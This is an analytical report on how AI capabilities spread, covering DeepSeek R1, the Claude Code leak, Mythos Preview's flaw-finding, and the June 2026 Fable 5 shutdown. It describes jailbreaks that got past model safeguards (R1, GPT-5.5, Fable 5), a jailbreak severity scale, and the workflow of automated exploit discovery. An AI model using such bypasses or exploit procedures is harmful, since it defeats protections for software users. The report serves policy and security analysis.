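R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming, came close in science and was well behind on factual recall. On the 2025 AIME, which neither model could have seen in training, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent. A week after R1's release, and after adjusting for writing style, R1 and o1 shared first place with a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from unnamed models.

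R1's safeguards were weaker than o1's. The researchers tested both models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. R1 gave unsafe answers 86 per cent of the time and o1 12 per cent. A filter on DeepSeek's own service cut R1's figure to 4 per cent, but the downloadable weights come without it.

### Would DeepSeek have got there anyway?

DeepSeek had most of what it needed before o1 appeared in September 2024. Its researchers had introduced GRPO in February, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The base model's training text ran to July, so the company had probably planned that model before o1 appeared too.

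DeepSeek also made little or no use of o1 itself. According to the preprint, o1 was difficult to reach from mainland China, so the researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. They acknowledged that the web pages in their training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such material on purpose. The data had a July cut-off, before o1's launch, so those answers can hardly have come from o1. If OpenAI had withdrawn o1 a week after launch, DeepSeek would have lost almost nothing.

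To rule out the influence of o1's reasoning more firmly, the team applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, too early to have learned from o1. The retrained model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. The preprint's wording suggests that the team ran these experiments before o1's launch, but it could mean only that Alibaba's model was older than o1. If the experiments did come first, DeepSeek was already pursuing the idea, at least on a small scale, before OpenAI showed that it worked.

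The researchers say little about o1's influence on their work. In the preprint, they credit o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and say that no published method had matched it. The main text of the Nature version doesn't mention o1. Guo and colleagues instead present the work there as a way to avoid relying on human-written reasoning examples, which they suspected were holding models back. Companies have little reason to advertise a competitor's influence, so the omission is only weak evidence that o1 had none.

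DeepSeek's early failures are better evidence that it helped to know the approach could work. Its first experiments with this kind of training used smaller models and brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Clear gains came only when the team moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and a laboratory that doubted the approach could work might have given up before then. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek knew that someone had succeeded, much as the Soviet government knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was worth funding. But the researchers don't date the failed experiments, and if they persisted through them before o1 appeared, they needed less encouragement than this suggests.

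Other researchers also seem to have changed direction because of o1. Alibaba released its model within months of o1 and before R1, so R1 cannot explain it. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cites a paper on shortening "o1-like reasoning" and several others on controlling how long models think. By then, o1 had become the name for a type of model. But R1 was also public, with its weights and a full description, and it probably prompted much of this later work. It is hard to say how much of the shift would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing about o1.

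### What set the pace with GPT-3

The closest study of this kind of catching up concerns GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but offered it only through its own servers. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study of nine such models, Ben Cottier found that Google's sister company DeepMind produced a better model after seven months. A team at Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3, which took 23 months.

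Computing power was the biggest obstacle. Cottier estimated that OpenAI had spent about $49 million on it, including trial runs, and Meta about $6 million two years later, when processors were more efficient and more of the know-how was public. The second biggest obstacle was finding engineers who had trained large models before. Ideas and data were not serious obstacles, because most of the insights became public and data was cheap by comparison. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the followers most, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models.

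DeepMind and Google already had the computers and the engineers. In Cottier's view, they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably making them larger would improve them. Proof of feasibility gave them that insight. DeepSeek was in a similar position in September 2024, and its remaining costs were much lower because it only had to add reasoning to an existing model. This may be why it needed four months, compared with Meta's 23.

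Smaller developers gained less from o1. DeepSeek's researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with reinforcement learning, and it solved 47 per cent of the AIME problems. The same base model solved 73 per cent when they used distillation instead, training it on answers and reasoning written by R1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so other developers could not train their models on it, but they gained an alternative when DeepSeek released a model that showed its reasoning in full.

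### How much time the proof saved

A companion article, *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models well before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Another researcher guessed that GPT-3 had moved other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

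Cottier also estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. One method gave a date two months after its actual publication, another 12 months and a third 25. He weighted these to get 11 months, but the answer depends heavily on the method. He could not separate the effects of the paper, inside information and public excitement. He noted that the excitement surged when users began posting what they had made with GPT-3, rather than when the paper came out. A company that publishes a result but lets nobody try the model may therefore motivate its rivals less.

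Six months is a reasonable starting estimate for o1 too, though DeepSeek's head start is a reason to lower it. The company already had the algorithm and had perhaps used it to teach a small model to reason. The main training runs for R1 took less than two weeks in total, so DeepSeek might have produced something similar in early 2025 without o1's example. It might instead have spent that year improving its ordinary models and returned to long reasoning later. The proof that o1 provided plausibly saved DeepSeek several months, but anything from almost no time to more than a year would fit the evidence. DeepSeek's internal plans from the summer of 2024 would narrow this range by showing whether it already meant to train a large model this way before it saw OpenAI's scores.

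## Claude Mythos Preview and the Claude Code leak: copied working methods

OpenAI let people see what o1 could do but hid how it had trained the model. In the spring of 2026, by contrast, outsiders learned a good deal about how Anthropic used its models, though the models themselves stayed on the company's servers. Some of this information came from the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, which the company published by accident. Anthropic deliberately disclosed the rest a week later, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and explained how it had used the model to find flaws in software.

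### Half a million lines of code

Claude Code is a harness, a program that lets Anthropic's models read and change a programmer's files and run commands. The models themselves run on Anthropic's servers. Programmers install Claude Code from npm, a public library of software. Companies usually scramble their code before publishing it there, so customers can run it but can't easily read it. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with a file that translated the scrambled code back into readable form.

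*Inside Claude Code* reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file, decoded the program and posted it on X. The program had more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the leak "human error in release packaging, not a security breach".

Anthropic promptly removed the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the maker of a competing tool, reports that Anthropic also sent copyright notices to GitHub, which disabled over 8,100 projects within hours. The notices hit legitimate projects as well as copies of the leak, which the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said was unintentional. Anthropic eventually narrowed its claim to 96 projects, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic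 Accidentally Leaked 512,000 Lines of Claude Code Source*. Anthropic reacted much faster than Meta had with LLaMA, but still too late to prevent the copying.

By then, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite the program in another language, Python. The notices did not cover this version, which Jin published before sunrise. About two hours later, 50,000 GitHub users had starred the project, called claw-code. A star is only a bookmark, so the number measures curiosity better than use. A version in a third language, Rust, soon followed.

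A takedown notice works best against text that matches the original, and a rewrite may not share any lines with it. But a translation can also infringe copyright, so Natural 20's newsletter *Claude Code Got Cloned in 2 Hours* is too confident in concluding that Anthropic "cannot touch it" because copyright protects a particular expression, not ideas or architecture. The makers of claw-code say it contains none of Anthropic's files, but heise's *Claude Code Leak* treats it as an open question whether an AI translation of code that an AI had largely written infringes anything.

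The speed of the rewrite matters more than the legal answer. One person with a coding agent rewrote the program in a night. Rewriting a program of this size by hand would have taken a team a long time, and a company could have used that time to find the copies and develop its product further.

### What a rival learns from a harness

The leaked code showed how Anthropic had solved problems that every maker of a coding agent faces. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak*, by the developer johnson00111, describes the loop in which the agent chooses and carries out its next step, a three-layer memory, and several features that Anthropic had built but not yet released. This is a clear case of Bostrom's template hazard, because a competitor can copy the memory design without repeating the experiments that led to it and can learn from the unreleased features what Anthropic is planning.

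The code did not include any model's weights. Anyone who runs claw-code still has to connect it to a model, and *The Scaffold Effect* suggests that a better harness adds little to what that model can solve. Source code also records what the engineers decided, but seldom what they tried first or why they gave it up. Anthropic's engineers will know which parts of the harness to change when the company's next model behaves differently, but people with a copy will have to work that out themselves.

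OpenAI probably gained little from the design, since it already had an agent good enough to do the rewriting. Smaller developers had more to learn. Kilo found that the biggest Reddit discussion of the leak was in a forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and that they were mostly interested in what the architecture revealed about building something similar. Some customers also benefited, including one who reported using the leaked code to find and repair a fault that had been wasting tokens.

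### A published procedure and a restricted model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training had asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

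Anthropic gave the model only to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Because the public never had Mythos Preview, there were no downloaded files and far fewer saved outputs than after an open launch, but Anthropic had still demonstrated the model's abilities very prominently.

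The announcement also described the general procedure, which was simple. The team put a copy of a program in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it work. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final one checked whether each report was real and important. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that the model finds more "with a weaker prompt" than its predecessors, which needed longer and more complicated instructions. A better model can therefore work with a simpler harness. People without access to Mythos Preview wanted to know whether improving the harness could also compensate for a less capable model.

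### Eight cheap models

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, offered an answer within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for two flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, was much subtler. One model identified the whole problem, another identified part of it, and a third described the code as robust.

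Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system that can use models from any supplier, so AISLE profits if customers agree with him. But he published the models' full answers, which let others check his grading.

One reader, Chase Brower, gave the smallest model the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, which Fort had not tried, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then repeated the test with seven models and added the results to his article. Only one reliably recognised that the repaired code was safe, and together they raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs. This makes the eight out of eight result less impressive, because a model that calls everything dangerous would get the same score. The models mostly described the real flaw correctly, so they weren't just guessing. But someone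 who ran them on a large program would have had to sort through many false reports, and Fort argued that this is why the surrounding system matters.

### Knowing where to look

Critics objected more fundamentally that AISLE had shown the models the right few lines out of a whole operating system, when finding those lines is most of the work. In the OpenBSD case, AISLE had also given a hint about what to consider. Semgrep, another security company, ran a test closer to Anthropic's procedure. It gave several models the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, without saying where in the file to look. None correctly identified either flaw. Fort had already acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but he argued that a well-designed harness narrows the search in much the same way. AISLE later reported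 that its own system had led cheap models to the FreeBSD flaw, but it did not report the same for OpenBSD.

The objection is a sound criticism of AISLE's claim about the models. It also shows what Anthropic gave away in its announcement. AISLE knew which lines of code to extract because Anthropic had just announced which flaws it had found. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the showcase flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have picked it in advance. Anyone who had read the announcement could skip the other runs. The test therefore gives a fair idea of what cheap models could do for a reader of the announcement on 9 April, but it doesn't establish what they could do on 6 April, before Anthropic published anything.

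Anthropic had planned for this by withholding the details of flaws that hadn't been patched, which were over 99 per cent of those it had found. For some of these, it published a digital fingerprint of its report, which reveals nothing about the flaw but will let the company prove later that it knew about it. Pointing out a patched flaw helps attackers only against people who haven't installed the patch.

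Anthropic could not withhold the general lesson that old, heavily tested software still contains serious flaws and that a language model with a simple procedure can find them. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. The lesson also reached defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project prompted many other organisations to search their own code with models that anyone can use.

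Specialists already knew the procedure. Fort described it as very close to what AISLE and others had already built. AISLE had been running its system since mid-2025 and had more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers' security teams the harness it had used with Mythos Preview. Cisco, one of Anthropic's partners, published a specification so that others could build a system like Cisco's. Both companies had decided that the method would help defenders more than attackers. That is plausible, given how much of the method was already known, but anyone, including attackers, can read Cisco's specification.

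### How exclusive was the model?

If the method was going to spread, the restriction could work only by keeping people away from the model. On launch day it did not keep everyone out. A small group from a private channel on the chat service Discord got in through the systems of an Anthropic contractor that employed one of them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that they had access before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. They still had access two weeks later.

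The consequences seem to have been minor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and Anthropic found no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's systems. They never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

The group that gained access to Mythos came to light only because its members told a reporter. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the views of David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security. He said that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also said that China must have had the model already, but his only evidence was how easily amateurs had got in.

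OpenAI's next model was a bigger problem for the restriction. Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports. About three weeks after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use through ChatGPT. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference is within the margin of error. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had given Mythos Preview 73 per cent a few weeks earlier, so its score had changed by more than the gap between the two models. Both models also completed a simulated attack on a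 company network, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

The timing makes this unusually good evidence about how close a rival was. OpenAI can't have been following a demonstration, as the students who rebuilt GPT-2 were, because the announcement was only three weeks old. It would have reached this level even if Anthropic had said nothing. Carlini and colleagues had written that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Every leading laboratory was working on such improvements, so there was already reason to expect others to reach the same level on their own.

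Access still differed despite the equal scores. OpenAI had put safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and reserved a more permissive version for vetted defenders. The institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

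Mythos Preview's tie with GPT-5.5 did not last either. The AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, and finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing's partners had been using the stronger version since April, and that some of the early benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

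Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. The margins are wide, but about four months is a reasonable estimate of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5.

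Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview seemed to raise fewer false alarms, probably because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. The restriction therefore limited the ability to build attacks much more than the ability to find flaws.

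### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A few weeks' head start was useful to these companies because they own their code and employ people to fix it.

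Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, did much worse. Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 of them. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to their maintainers by 22 May, 75 had been repaired. The company gave several reasons, including that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. It also admitted that it was adding to the workload of already overwhelmed maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of repairs "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

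More time did not help much in getting flaws repaired. Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 repaired flaws of all severities in May. Anthropic's public list showed 202 in early September and 217 on 2 November, by which time total findings had grown from 23,019 to 37,966. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of October, Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates by hand and said its staff's capacity was the bottleneck. Anthropic has since let maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

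The figure of 217 understates what the project achieved. Mozilla alone repaired more flaws than that, so the list leaves out much of what the partners did with their own software. It also omits many of Anthropic's own discoveries. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number on the list. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that the flaws were repaired in time.

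Flaws that have been found but not fixed are a separate risk. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and warned that the longer the delay, the more of the findings others would discover. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Some may be flaws that Anthropic had listed twice. But if other people found any of them independently, attackers could have done so too, and restricting access to Mythos Preview did nothing to prevent that.

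Defenders who used a publicly available model on their own code moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, business customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thought they were faster mainly because they were fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

Anthropic has gradually widened access, first to about 150 more organisations and then, in October, through a three-tier system, which Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In June it also released Mythos Preview's successors, which it briefly had to withdraw. The months of restricted access would have helped open-source software more if there had been more people to check bug reports and write fixes. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits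 for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

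## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: models withdrawn in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted both, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Some US organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

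### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Because classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests, Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than at any earlier launch. Before the release, government institutes, outside firms and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

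Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak and reported it to the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

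Officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak therefore probably explains the timing of the order better than the decision to issue it.

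The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, but "Dario refused". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

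### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available in any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, but he did not order it to shut anything down. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

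The second half of that requirement reflects a rule on "deemed exports". Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if the person is in the United States. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone.

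Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that such letters did not require review by other departments, as licence applications do. This made the order quick to issue, but it meant nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check whether the company could comply without a worldwide shutdown. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers it relied on were never meant for systems that people only reach over the internet.

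### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said they were already known. It then gave the same work to other models. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

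If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product and did not explain how it ran the comparison. AISLE's experiment in April had shown how much easier the job becomes when testers point a weak model at the right lines of code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Several other security specialists signed a letter urging the government to reverse the order. They argued that the jailbreak also worked on other models, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

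The government never published its own assessment. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Haiku could write the same demonstration, because Haiku has no stronger ability to unlock. Someone who has found one gap in Fable 5's safeguards might find a wider one and reach abilities that no other public model has. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions a reported fear, attributed only to anonymous sources, that a group linked to China might use the exploit.

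Anthropic based its argument on what the jailbreak had done, while the government was worried about what the next one might do. That worry was reasonable in principle, since Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But it applies to every powerful model with safeguards, and nothing in the Amazon report suggested that a universal jailbreak was any closer. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence does not justify a worldwide shutdown, though the unpublished assessment may contain something worse.

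Officials had a stronger complaint about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic built a fix once the models were offline, but it could have started on one without a shutdown.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting one. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

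- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score fairly high on the others, since the company also described the technique as simple. Its overall rating would therefore depend heavily on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic did not specify in June. A simple average would rate an easy but useless technique as moderately serious, while multiplying the scores would rate it close to harmless. The first criterion also needs an independent tester, because the only comparison with weaker models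 published in June came from Anthropic, whose own product was offline.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and let it restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. These organisations could give access to their foreign employees. This solved the nationality problem for the group by making each organisation responsible for a known set of people. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline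 until the government lifted all the controls.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Fable 5 then passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. The 99 per cent figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic repeated that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If the government had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, as press reports suggested it wanted to, Fable 5 might never have returned.

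Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help write standards for future models. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. These commitments may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

### What the shutdown took back

Live access ended within five hours of the letter. Users had never received the weights, so they had no copies to keep running. In this respect the withdrawal worked far better than those of LLaMA or DeepNude.

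Knowledge of the jailbreak could not be withdrawn. People at Amazon, Anthropic, several government offices and at least one outside firm knew the details, and Anthropic had described the general approach in its public statement on the day of the shutdown. But Anthropic made most of that knowledge useless for every user at once by retraining a classifier on its own servers. The DNA companies had done much the same by updating their screening software.

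Users also kept whatever Fable 5 had produced for them in its first three days. Anthropic had a record of this output because it had required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customer data to investigate jailbreaks. If it found a serious attack in those logs, it could warn the victim, which Meta could not do for LLaMA. On 12 June, Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

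Three days may also be enough to collect material for distillation. Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. This is unproven, but when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total. If the allegation is true, a developer can learn a good deal from a closed model in a very short time, and a withdrawal has to come almost immediately to prevent it.

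People had also learned what Fable 5 was like. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that its main advance was needing less help. Experienced developers could already get similar results from other models by building an elaborate harness, but Fable 5 could take a difficult goal from an ordinary user and work out how to reach it. Rivals therefore knew what to aim for. They probably learned little about hacking, since they had already seen from Mythos Preview in April what such models could do, and Epoch AI found only a modest improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 on tests of cyber ability.

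### How far behind the open models were

The shutdown delayed Fable 5 by less than three weeks. A permanent ban would have kept its abilities from the public only until somebody else released an equivalent model. The government could restrict a closed equivalent too, so the firmer limit on what a ban can achieve is the release of an open-weight one.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most direct measurement of that limit. The researchers took a new open-weight model, found the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. They gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a person with little security experience and others for an expert with ten or more years. They also used simulated company networks in which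 a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself.

The most capable open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It trailed by four months on the short tasks and just under seven months on the best-known simulated network. In unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
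| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months |

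The gap of four to seven months applies only to the best open models, and the others are further behind. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had come out seven months earlier and had not been the strongest even then. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had only a few networks and could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. AISI warned that the result did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

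Open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with a weaker model, but repetition doesn't help if there is a step the model can never complete.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July gave the first sign of whether open models would catch up with the April jump. CAISI (2026) reports that in the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did much worse at turning known flaws into attacks. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the leading models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

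These figures come from a small set of tests, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the institutes could run. They also compare raw ability, since the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker without a jailbreak, the practical gap was therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

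Even so, the length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in April. Kimi K3 completed it three months later, in July, but in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had by then managed six or seven. Kimi K3 was therefore more than three months behind on reliability.

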